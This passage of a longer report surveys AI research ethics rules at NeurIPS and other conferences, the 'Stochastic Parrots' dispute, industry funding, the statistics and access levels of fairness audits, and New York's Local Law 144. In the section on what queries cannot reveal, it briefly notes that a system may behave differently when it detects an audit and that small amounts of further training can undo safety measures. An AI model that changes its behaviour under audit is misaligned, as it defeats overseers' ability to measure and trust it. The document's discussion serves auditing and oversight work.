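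The organisers left it unclear how a bad statement would affect a submission. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that the conference's FAQ ruled out rejecting a paper solely for its statement, while the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. These rules were compatible, since a paper with an excellent statement could still rely on data that nobody should have collected, but authors were understandably confused.

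NeurIPS tried out ethics review in the same year. It appointed an ethics advisor and 22 ethics reviewers, according to Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). Ordinary reviewers could flag a paper, which went to the ethics reviewers if its technical reviews were strong. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that 13 papers reached this stage. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic data. According to Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. That appears to conflict with the call for papers and with the rejection of four papers that had strong technical reviews.

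Some researchers were hostile to the new requirement. *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), by Partnership on AI, CIFAR and the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes an attitude that Deborah Raji calls "over-the-wall", in which researchers hand their results to engineers and consider the engineers responsible for any use. Raji responded that companies now do or share in much of the research, so there is often little separation between the two groups.

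In 2021 new NeurIPS organisers, who had surveyed authors, replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. It covered reproducibility, research practice and ethics, and included a question about whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Authors could discuss these effects anywhere in the paper, or not at all. Such discussion now counted towards the page limit, so NeurIPS allowed an extra page, which authors could use for anything.

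### What authors wrote

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS published in 2020. The median length was 138 words. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its analysis of misuse, bias and energy use.

About 10% of papers opted out of including a statement. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications, so most theory papers included some kind of statement even though the rules didn't require one. Statements contained an average of 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is crude, because an author may mention healthcare as a benefit without using a positive word.

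Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely. Efficiency was the most common subject, at 30%, and authors often didn't explain how a more efficient method would help anybody outside the field. Bias or fairness came up in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and jobs in 6%. Some authors listed only benefits. Others added a sentence about misuse at the end. In one statement, a warning about military uses of reinforcement learning was followed by "Our work is no exception." Some authors repeated the wording that NeurIPS had suggested for work with no foreseeable consequences.

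Ashurst and colleagues also cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted a paper that year. Respondents tended to see the statement as a burden, though most had spent less than two hours on it. 16% had asked for outside help, and some who supported the rule thought the most valuable part was having to think the matter through.

When the section became optional, most authors stopped writing one. Liu and colleagues found a discussion of societal impact in 768 papers from 2021, or 33%, compared with about 90% the year before. They used a program that searched for phrases such as "societal impact", so it may have missed some discussions. They read a dozen of the 1,566 papers it had not flagged and found no discussion in any. That sample is small, but even if a fifth of the unflagged papers had discussed societal impact, fewer than half of all papers would have done so.

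The statements that authors did write in 2021 seldom went beyond naming a problem. Liu and colleagues analysed a random sample of 231:

- 36% discussed benefits, although NeurIPS had asked about harms.
- 14% described harm by malicious users, often with the same few examples, such as faked videos.
- 11% proposed some way to reduce the harm.
- 2% (five papers) had actually done something about it. The authors of one, worried about the energy used to train large models, had developed a cheaper approximation.

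Many authors passed responsibility to whoever might apply their method, or argued that their paper was no worse than others in its subfield. Such arguments can be correct. The inventor of a general method for grouping data, for example, doesn't know who will use it and wouldn't find out by writing a paragraph of speculation.

### How ethics review works

In 2021 any NeurIPS reviewer or area chair (a senior researcher who oversees the reviewing of a group of papers) could flag a paper by ticking a box on the review form and choosing the type of concern. According to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), the organisers had recruited 105 ethics reviewers, many from outside machine learning, and assigned two to each flagged paper, however poor its chances of acceptance. A flagged paper's authors could read the ethics reviews and reply.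 If a problem looked serious, the conference chairs decided what to do.

NeurIPS reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference conditionally accepted eight papers, all of which were eventually accepted after changes. It rejected another because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. NAACL, a language technology conference, had similar results that year. *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) reports that about 150 papers were flagged. Seven of these were conditionally accepted, and one of the seven was ultimately rejected.

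Reviewers were inconsistent in flagging papers for ethical concerns. In one experiment, two separate committees reviewed the same 882 NeurIPS papers. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers and those on the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. When one committee flagged a paper, the other did so only about one time in seven. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 882), so the flags did carry some information.

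Some reviewers flagged papers only because the results were poorly presented. Others missed papers that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons, and the organisers found those papers only by searching for the datasets' names late in the process. When a paper had two ethics reviews, the reviewers disagreed about whether it raised an ethical issue in about 26% of cases. Both saw an issue in about 39%, and neither did in 35%.

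### Whether the rules help

The best evidence for ethics review comes from individual papers it improved. Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from 2021. In one case, the authors had used 80 Million Tiny Images, a withdrawn image dataset, because an earlier paper had used it. They agreed to switch datasets after an ethics reviewer objected. In another case, a reviewer recommended dropping experiments that predicted whether people were attractive.

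Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews and were always open to at least some of the suggestions. But they had good reason to be agreeable while waiting for a decision on their paper, and most reviews of rejected papers are not public. Two thirds of the reviews recommended adding material, usually more discussion or documentation, and only 6% recommended removing any.

Impact statements have weaker support. They can prompt an author to think, and they show which risks the field already recognises. But nobody enforced a standard of quality, and Ashurst and colleagues concluded that in many ways the process encouraged authors to do the minimum. *A Culture of Ethical AI* recommends combining checklists with more open-ended statements, because checklists get people started but can narrow what they look for. It also recommends training reviewers through exercises instead of lectures.

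*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) argues that conference rules take effect only at the end of a project, after researchers have settled on their data and methods. A conference can make authors replace a dataset at that point, but they may already have spent a year on a bad idea. The paper proposes a review board that talks to researchers at the start of a project.

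The rules probably do more to catch definite faults, such as missing consent or the use of a withdrawn dataset, than to help researchers foresee distant harm. A trained reviewer can check for these faults against a list. Supporters of the 2020 rule most wanted writing a statement to change what researchers worked on next, but none of these studies followed authors to find out whether it did.

### Requirements in 2026

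NeurIPS has kept its 2021 arrangement and added to it. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires the checklist but not a separate section on impact. Under its guidance to reviewers, answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection. Reviewers and area chairs can flag possible violations of a code of ethics. The code bars, for example, research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and the use of withdrawn datasets except in work that audits or criticises them. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality.

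Other conferences have chosen different combinations of requirements. By 2024 ICML, another large machine learning conference, required a separate impact statement, but it provided a standard sentence for authors who felt their work had no consequences they had to highlight. This more or less encourages boilerplate, but it also saves theorists from having to make up their own. The main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which covers language technology, has required a limitations section since 2023.

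### The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots"

Authors may also need their employer's approval to publish. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. They wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others, and submitted it to FAccT.

The paper argued that training large language models, which were becoming important to Google's business, used a great deal of energy, and that the people most likely to suffer from climate change were among the least likely to benefit from the models. It also argued that text collected from the internet over-represented dominant viewpoints, and that the collections had grown too large to document properly. The authors called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it stitched words together by probability without reference to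 meaning, and readers mistook the fluent result for the work of a mind. They wanted developers to weigh the costs before building larger models and to put more effort into choosing and documenting the data.

In November 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google employees off it. Gebru asked who had criticised the paper and what exactly they had said, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. Google replied in early December that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and objected to an email in which she had criticised the company to colleagues. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

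Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had sent the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, although the company needed two weeks to review it. He also said it ignored relevant work, including research on making models more efficient and on reducing bias. Gebru's supporters replied that Google often approved papers at short notice, and that internal reviewers normally checked for confidential information and left the literature review to referees. Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the way her departure had made some staff question their place at the company.

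Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. FAccT published the paper in March, listing Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and suspended Google's sponsorship of that year's conference.

Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, but Google chose the date, so "resignation" is a poor description of her departure. Dean's criticisms of the paper may have had some merit, but authors usually answer such criticisms by adding a few paragraphs. Google instead demanded that the paper be withdrawn or that its Google authors take their names off it. The referees at FAccT evidently thought the paper good enough to publish. That doesn't settle every technical point, but it counts against the claim that the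 work was too weak.

### What the ethics conferences published

Laufer and colleagues surveyed members of the FAccT community not long after this dispute. They emailed 918 authors, reviewers and organisers and received 60 replies, a response rate of 6.5%. None of those who described their politics chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The replies show what some members worried about, but not how common any view was.

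Respondents generally thought FAccT had exposed them to ideas from other disciplines, and rated it 3.95 out of 5 for this. They were less happy with peer review by people from so many fields. They also described a split between those who valued gradual improvements and those who thought only radical change counted as progress. Some engineers felt despised. Others complained that authors kept improving technologies without asking whether anyone should use them.

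The analysis of the papers themselves is firmer evidence. Fairness was a topic in 69% of them, and transparency and accountability in 26% each. Work on accountability mostly proposed technical auditing tools or standards for industry to use on itself, with little discussion of regulation or enforcement. Of the 75 papers that used an existing dataset, 17% used ProPublica's COMPAS data. Only 23 papers in the whole collection used original data.

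In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) looked at AIES as well. They read the abstract, introduction and conclusion of 526 papers from the two conferences' first four years. They called a paper "concrete" if it dealt with an existing use of technology or with particular people, and "abstract" if it relied on hypothetical cases or treated fairness mainly as mathematics. They also judged how seriously each paper engaged with AI's unequal effects on different groups.

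| | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers read | 97 | 180 |
| Concrete | 41% | 59% |
| No mention of unequal effects | 61% | 29% |
| Substantial attention to unequal effects | 12% | 37% |

Over the four years, 40% of the papers did not mention unequal effects and another 31% mentioned them only in passing. Half the AIES papers did not mention them, a larger share than at FAccT. Papers that named the affected groups nearly always identified them by race (102 papers) or gender (89). Age came next, in 14 papers, and disability appeared in five.

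Birhane and colleagues were especially critical of how researchers used the COMPAS data. Many treated it as a convenient test for a new definition of fairness, without asking how police had come to make the arrests or whether a fairer score would leave defendants better off.

Two annotators read most of the papers and agreed closely, which shows that they applied the categories consistently but not that the categories measure quality. A paper on explaining a model's decisions may have no reason to discuss unequal effects, and a proof about error rates can change how people interpret audits. The label "inadequate", given to a few papers, depends even more on the reader's views. One of these papers described a system for directing social services in Los Angeles to people likely to be arrested again. Birhane and colleagues praised its discussion of equity but thought it paid too little attention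 to racism in the justice system. Another reader might think that topic belonged in a separate paper. The complaint about COMPAS is more convincing because arrest data has known problems.

### Industry money and authorship

Several of Laufer and colleagues' respondents worried about the technology industry's influence on FAccT. They wanted the conference to be more careful about giving senior positions to company researchers and to demand fuller disclosure of funding. Some also wanted to keep industry involved, because it employs many good researchers.

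Companies have close ties to the field. Ashurst and colleagues found that 39% of papers at NeurIPS 2020 had at least one author with an industry affiliation, and 16% had one from Google or another part of its parent company, Alphabet. Those figures cover machine learning in general, but companies also fund research on ethics. In 2019, Amazon agreed to share the cost of a US government research programme on fairness in AI, and Facebook funded the start of an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich. In "The Grey Hoodie Project" (AIES 2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that, among computer science faculty at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. They compared this to the tobacco industry's funding of medical research.

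None of this proves that the money changed anyone's results. A company may fund a researcher because it already likes their work, and a grant to a department may have nothing to do with a particular paper. Demonstrating bias would require comparing funded and unfunded studies of the same question, as reviewers of drug trials have done. "Stochastic Parrots" had Google authors and criticized the kind of system Google was building. But a count of published papers would miss any that a company persuaded its staff to drop.

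NeurIPS now requires authors to disclose, in the final version of an accepted paper, how their work was funded and any relevant financial interests from the previous three years. Referees don't see this disclosure while judging the paper, so the rule would not have addressed the complaint that Young and colleagues made about the Pymetrics audit. The disclosures will make it easier to compare the findings of researchers who take industry money with those of researchers who don't.

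## What an outside auditor can learn from queries, and what needs deeper access

Most independent auditors have only black-box access. They can use a system's outputs to estimate how it treats different groups. The estimate's precision depends mainly on how many outputs they collect and how they choose the inputs.

### Estimating a gap

Suppose an auditor draws real applications at random, submits them to a hiring tool, and finds that it selects 50% of 500 men and 45% of 500 women. Another random draw would have given slightly different rates, so the auditor should report an interval around the 5-point gap. With n cases in each group, the standard error of the gap between rates p₁ and p₂ is

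√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n),

or about 3.2 points here. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −1.2 to 11.2 points. The results are therefore compatible with no gap at all and with a gap of 11 points.

The outcome in such a case depends on which side bears the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test and compares the test's starting assumption to a legal presumption. If the law allowed a gap of up to 8 points, an auditor who had to prove a violation would fail on these figures, and so would a company that had to prove compliance. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) prefer reporting the interval to giving a pass or fail. They suggest that a regulator might declare a violation only if the whole interval lies above the limit. This rule puts the burden on the auditor, so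 an audit with few cases will rarely find a violation.

### How many cases an audit needs

The power of an audit is its chance of detecting a gap of a given size if that gap exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at a significance level of 5%, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap.

To be significant at that level, a measured gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured gap varies around the true one, so a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass only about half the time. For it to pass 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

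n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

To detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 45%, the auditor needs 7.85 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 independent cases in each group. Detecting a difference between 50% and 49% takes about 39,000 in each group. The second gap is a fifth as large, and because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting it takes about 25 times as many cases.

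Used in reverse, the formula gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest gap that an audit of a given size can reliably find. For the invented hiring audit of 100 men and 100 women described earlier, this is about 20 points. An audit that small could find "no significant difference" even if the company's tool had a serious problem.

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) notes that auditors have had little guidance on these calculations, especially when one group is much smaller than the other. The precision of a comparison depends largely on the size of the smaller group. With 3,120 applications split equally between women and men, an auditor can detect a gap of 5 percentage points. If only a tenth of the applications come from women, the smallest detectable gap rises to more than 8 points. Comparing false negative rates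 takes even more data, because only qualified applicants count towards those rates.

### Matched pairs and repeated questions

Auditors can manage with fewer cases if they submit each application twice and change only the name, because differences between applicants then no longer blur the comparison. Only the pairs that receive two different answers contribute to the gap. If D is the share of such pairs and d is the gap, the auditor needs roughly

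7.85 × (D − d²) ÷ d² pairs.

Suppose the tool favours the man's version in 7.5% of pairs and the woman's in 2.5%. Then D, the share of pairs that receive different answers, is 10%, the gap is 5 points, and about 300 pairs are enough. That is 600 submissions instead of 3,120. If the auditor had paired unrelated applicants, 50% of the pairs would have received different answers, and the formula would again give about 1,560 pairs. The reduction is smaller if the system answers partly at random, because identical applications will sometimes receive different answers.

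The two versions in a pair must also differ only in the detail being tested. *Biases in the Blind Spot (2026)* describes an audit of language models making decisions about jobs, loans and university places, in which another language model writes the altered versions. That model may change more than the intended detail, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed changes. Even perfect pairs measure only the effect of the detail the auditor changed, so they would have missed the bias in the health algorithm.

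*The Dice Roll Method (2026)*, a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, warns that repeated answers from one model are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of queries. If an auditor submits n applications m times each, and answers to the same application have correlation r, the results are worth about nm ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r) independent answers. With a correlation of 0.8, submitting 100 applications ten times each gives 1,000 answers that are worth about 122 independent ones.

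Simple formulas often don't fit such designs, so auditors can simulate the audit many times with a known gap and count how often they detect it. *AgentFairBench (2026)*, a test for discrimination by language models that act as agents, reports power figures of this kind. With 12 matched sets of job applicants and two runs of each, the test had a 77% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) but only a 33% chance of detecting a medium one (0.5). Reaching 97% for the medium effect would take about 50 sets. If a test with 12 sets finds nothing, the result is fair evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a medium one.

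### Active auditing

In an active audit, the auditor uses earlier answers to choose the next query. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above a secret cutoff somewhere between $0 and $128,000. The auditor first submits an application with an income of $64,000. If the lender refuses it, the cutoff must be higher, so the next application lists $96,000. Each answer halves the range, and after seven answers the auditor knows the cutoff to within $1,000. With income statistics for men and women, the auditor can then calculate the gap in approval rates. Estimating that gap to within a percentage point from a random sample would take thousands of applications.

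*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) extended this idea to more complicated models. The auditor knows the population and the family of models that the company's model belongs to, such as weighted sums of the inputs, but not which model in that family the company uses. The models that fit every answer so far make up the "version space", and each implies a gap between groups. The auditor chooses questions that bring the largest and smallest of these gaps closer together. When those two are within 2ε of each other, their midpoint is within ε of the true gap.

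A perfect strategy would have to consider every possible sequence of answers, and Yan and Zhang showed that even approximating it is computationally infeasible, under standard assumptions. Their practical algorithm works like this:

1. Fit a guess at the model to the answers so far.
2. Find a small set of questions such that all models in the family that agree with the guess on those questions have nearly the same gap.
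3. Put the questions to the company's model. If the answers match the guess, stop. If not, use the mistake to improve the guess, and start again.

The algorithm also guards against a company that changes its model after the audit. If an auditor checks a random 500 of 1,000 women's applications, the company could keep those 500 decisions and reverse others, moving the selection rate for women by up to 50 percentage points. After Yan and Zhang's audit, by contrast, any model in the family that still gives the audited answers must have nearly the same gap. They call such an estimate "manipulation-proof", but the guarantee doesn't hold if the company switches to a model from another family.

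An active audit can save more queries when the model is simpler. Random sampling takes on the order of 1/ε² queries to reach an error of ε, or 10,000 for an error of one percentage point. For weighted-sum models with d inputs, when each group's inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution, the best method needs roughly d or 1/ε² queries, whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 20 inputs, the saving could be very large. But Yan and Zhang proved that for sufficiently complex model families, no method does much better than random sampling in the worst case.

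They tested the algorithm on simple models trained on the COMPAS data and on school records, using 20 to 120 queries. It left the narrowest range of possible gaps at every query limit. Its average estimate was not consistently closer to the truth than an older active method's, so its main advantage was protection against later changes.

### Active audits of language models

A large language model belongs to a family far too complex for Yan and Zhang's algorithm. Hartmann and colleagues propose BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), which replaces the family with small stand-in models. It compares how well a system ranks cases in two groups, measured by the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

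1. Submit a small starting sample that represents both groups, and record the scores.
2. Train two copies of BERT, a small, older language model, to reproduce those scores approximately. Push one towards the largest gap that still fits the scores, and the other towards the smallest.
3. Take the two gaps as the ends of an interval, and stop if it is narrow enough.
4. Otherwise, submit the texts on which the two copies disagree most, and return to step 2.

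Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on a hate speech detector into which they had built a large bias, with a gap of about 0.14. They also tested it on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's occupations from short biographies. The table compares how many queries BAFA and stratified sampling needed before the average error over 20 runs fell below each limit. Stratified sampling draws a random sample that keeps the groups in proportion.

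| System and error limit | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detector, 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech detector, 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The savings at the strict limit are impressive. The last row means little, because the true gaps for GPT-4.1-mini were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor could have guessed zero without sending any queries and been within 0.05.

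The intervals have a more serious problem. The researchers knew the true gap, so they could count the queries needed, but a real auditor would have to rely on the interval to decide when to stop. The interval contained the true gap at least 95% of the time for the hate speech detector, but only 33% to 37% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini. There it missed by about 0.01 on average, which is below the strict limit but could be as much as half the gap. Hartmann and colleagues say that such an interval is not a guarantee when the stand-in differs from the audited system.

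BAFA also needs known correct answers for its texts, and repeatedly training the stand-ins takes computing power that small organisations may lack. BAFA looks most useful for regular monitoring when queries are expensive or limited. An auditor who has to defend an interval before a regulator would be safer with a random sample.

### Questions that queries cannot answer

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, however well the auditor chooses the queries. A system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so auditors can find failures but can't prove that there are none. A random sample can still put bounds on a difference in selection rates between groups, but it will probably miss a failure that affects one input in a million. A system may also behave differently when it detects an audit.

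An outside auditor can learn little from queries about why a system behaves as it does. If a chatbot refuses a request, the auditor may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. Asking the model to explain itself is not a reliable way to find out, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

**White-box access** lets the auditor examine what a model has represented internally. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to a user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for signs of flattery. White-box access also lets the auditor train a simple program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user has expressed conservative or liberal views. If the probes fail, the model probably isn't using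 that information. This is stronger evidence than a set of harmless conversations, though a better probe might still succeed. If a probe does succeed, the auditor must still find out whether the information affects the answers.

An auditor who can train the model further can also check whether an ability the developer tried to remove is really gone. Researchers have found that a small amount of additional training can undo safety measures in large language models. This matters if the developer plans to publish the model or let customers retrain it.

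An auditor with access to **training data** can check whether a developer used material it should never have had. Researchers who examined widely used image collections found hateful content and images of child sexual abuse that others had overlooked. A model trained on such images might never reproduce them, so an auditor could not rely on its outputs to determine whether they were used. Access to the data also helps establish whether a developer used copyrighted work.

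**Company documents** can show what the company knew and when. Only they can show, for example, whether staff found a disparity before launch and released the product anyway. Records of earlier tests save time because the auditor can concentrate on what the company did not check. Notes on who labelled the training examples may suggest where to look for bias, for instance if nearly all the labellers came from one country.

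*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts that queries cannot show a developer's intentions or working practices, but still recommends black-box access as the minimum for every audit. It argues that evidence from queries is the easiest to attribute to the system itself, since a flaw in the training data may never affect a decision. Auditors can also repeat the same test after the company retrains its model or replaces it with a different kind, and can try situations that have not yet arisen. The paper considers access to the whole development process unnecessary in many cases.

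The access an auditor needs depends on the question, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. An auditor with enough suitable cases can measure a gap in selection rates, and would learn little more about it from the model's parameters. The auditor does need deeper access to find rare failures, trace a cause or judge the company's conduct.

### The companies' objections

Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and private data about applicants or patients, and that a stolen model could help criminals. Casper and colleagues think fear of embarrassment or legal liability may also motivate them. They note that Google, when lobbying the European Union in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. Tests usually do measure performance better than reading code does, but Google's claim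 doesn't address questions about training data or what the company knew.

One answer is graded access, such as the "de facto" white-box access described earlier, which a company could offer through a programming interface. Auditors might first develop their tests on a mock version, then send them to the company to run on the real model and data. Such an interface is hard to design because some combinations of internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

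Alternatively, auditors could work in a secure room at the company. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them from about 80 countries. Working on site would let AI auditors run more flexible tests than an interface allows, but it would require travel and take more time. Contracts could add confidentiality duties and rules against conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that these measures could make auditors about as safe as a developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. Even so, each auditor is one more person who could leak something. The contracts should also protect the model without keeping the findings secret, or the public will learn nothing from the audit.

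Queries alone can still expose trade secrets. In the loan example, the auditor learned the lender's whole rule. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, measure how much an audit leaks by how far the answers narrow down the possible models. If the answers reduce 1,000 candidates to 20, the audit has leaked log₂(1,000 ÷ 20), or about 5.6 bits.

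Ajarra and Basu propose that the auditor submit people from different groups together and learn only which of them the model treats better. In their tests, this leaked much less information than an audit that reconstructs the model, and it still gave accurate estimates of the gap between groups. When decisions are yes or no, the protection is only partial, because learning that one applicant did better than another reveals both decisions.

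Protecting privacy can make an audit less accurate. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. They found that removing or altering data about individuals to protect privacy could greatly increase the error in fairness measures. Generating artificial records that imitate the real ones carries a particular risk, because it may leave out unusual people, who are more likely to belong to minorities.

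Totals are easier to protect. A company could publish the number of right and wrong decisions for each group, adding a little random noise to hide any individual's contribution. This may be enough to calculate error rates, but the auditor would have to trust the counts and could not examine any subgroup the company had left out.

### Legal protection for good-faith research

Researchers who work without a company's agreement risk losing their accounts or being sued, as the earlier disputes over scraping showed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies voluntarily make two promises to protect such research, including red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Under a "legal safe harbor", a company would not take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest, provided the researchers followed established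 practices for disclosing security flaws. Under a "technical safe harbor", it would not close their accounts for such research.

The most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge of whether research was done in good faith. When the proposal appeared, Meta and Anthropic both kept that decision for themselves. A researcher with embarrassing findings could hardly rely on such a promise, because the company could later decide that the work didn't qualify. An outside judge would make the protection more dependable and also let a company challenge someone who used research as a cover for stealing data.

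These promises would not bind prosecutors, and a company that made them voluntarily could later withdraw them. They would protect people who already have query access, but would not give them access to a model's parameters, its training data or the company's records. A researcher still needs the company's consent or a legal right of access to see those.

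## Laws that require audits, from 2021

In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require companies to get bias audits of commercial software. It covers software that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotion. Such a law can give auditors rights they would otherwise have to negotiate for, such as access to data and the freedom to publish. But it also has to specify which companies need an audit, what the auditor may see and who checks the result, and New York's law left much of that open.

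### What New York requires

An employer or employment agency in New York City may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. The rules took effect on 5 July 2023, after two delays.

Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), auditors are independent if they have never helped build, sell or use the tool and, during the audit, do not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor still picks and pays the auditor, so these are contracted audits in this report's terms.

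If a tool sorts applicants into yes and no, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, which the rule calls the scoring rate. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, which the Pymetrics audit had left out.

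Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and the median is 60 points. If 55 men and 45 women score above 60, the scoring rates are 55% and 45%, and the impact ratio for women is 45 ÷ 55 = 0.82. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of those are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the rate for men. The published figure would still be 0.82, because the rule tests a cutoff at the median rather than the employer's actual cutoff.

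Another difficulty is that the smallest groups may never get a usable result. In DCWP's own example of a yes-or-no tool, which screens 2,571 CVs, the impact ratio is 0.98 for women and at least 0.84 for every racial category. Of the 14 combinations of sex and race, only Native American women fall below 0.8, at 0.79. They account for just 17 of the 2,571 CVs, and the auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sensible, since the ratio would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of these women. The auditor must still report the number of people in the group, their selection rate and the reason for leaving them out.

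Employers must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of their website, including the source of the data, the numbers of applicants, the rates and the impact ratios. They must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it and explain how to ask for another selection process if one is available, though the rule does not require them to offer one.

### A measure with no pass mark

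The impact ratio comes from federal guidelines on hiring tests. Under their four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "disparate impact", which means that a practice shuts out one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Agencies use the rule only to choose which cases to examine more closely. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 may be able to show that the needs of the job justify the test, and one with a ratio of 0.9 can still lose a discrimination case.

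Local Law 144 uses the ratio but sets no threshold. Under this law alone, an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and go on using the tool. The city was relying on publicity, applicants avoiding biased employers, and other discrimination laws.

An employer who publishes a bad impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Null Compliance* that a single continuing violation of Local Law 144 could cost at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client to keep a bad audit secret and risk the fine.

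Federal enforcement has also become less likely. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. According to a June 2026 federal memo reported in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination. Title VII has expressly allowed disparate impact claims since 1991, so applicants can still sue, but they would have to pay for the case themselves and would need to know that a tool had rejected them.

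### How pooled data can hide a failing employer

Auditors normally have to use "historical data", meaning results from real applicants, but they can combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

Suppose ten employers use one tool, and each receives applications from 100 men and 100 women. Nine of them set it up so that it selects 50 men and 50 women. The tenth uses a different setting, and the tool selects 50 men and 20 women.

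| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine employers | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| The tenth employer | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| All ten together | 500 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

All ten employers can post the 0.94 and comply with the rule. Someone applying to the tenth would see a reassuring number based mostly on other companies' data. Pooling is useful when a small employer has too few applicants for a meaningful audit, but the auditor could report the employer's own figures next to the pooled ones.

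For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was used in the audit it posted. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted reports on tools made by HireVue, and some of the results appeared to come from the same analyses.

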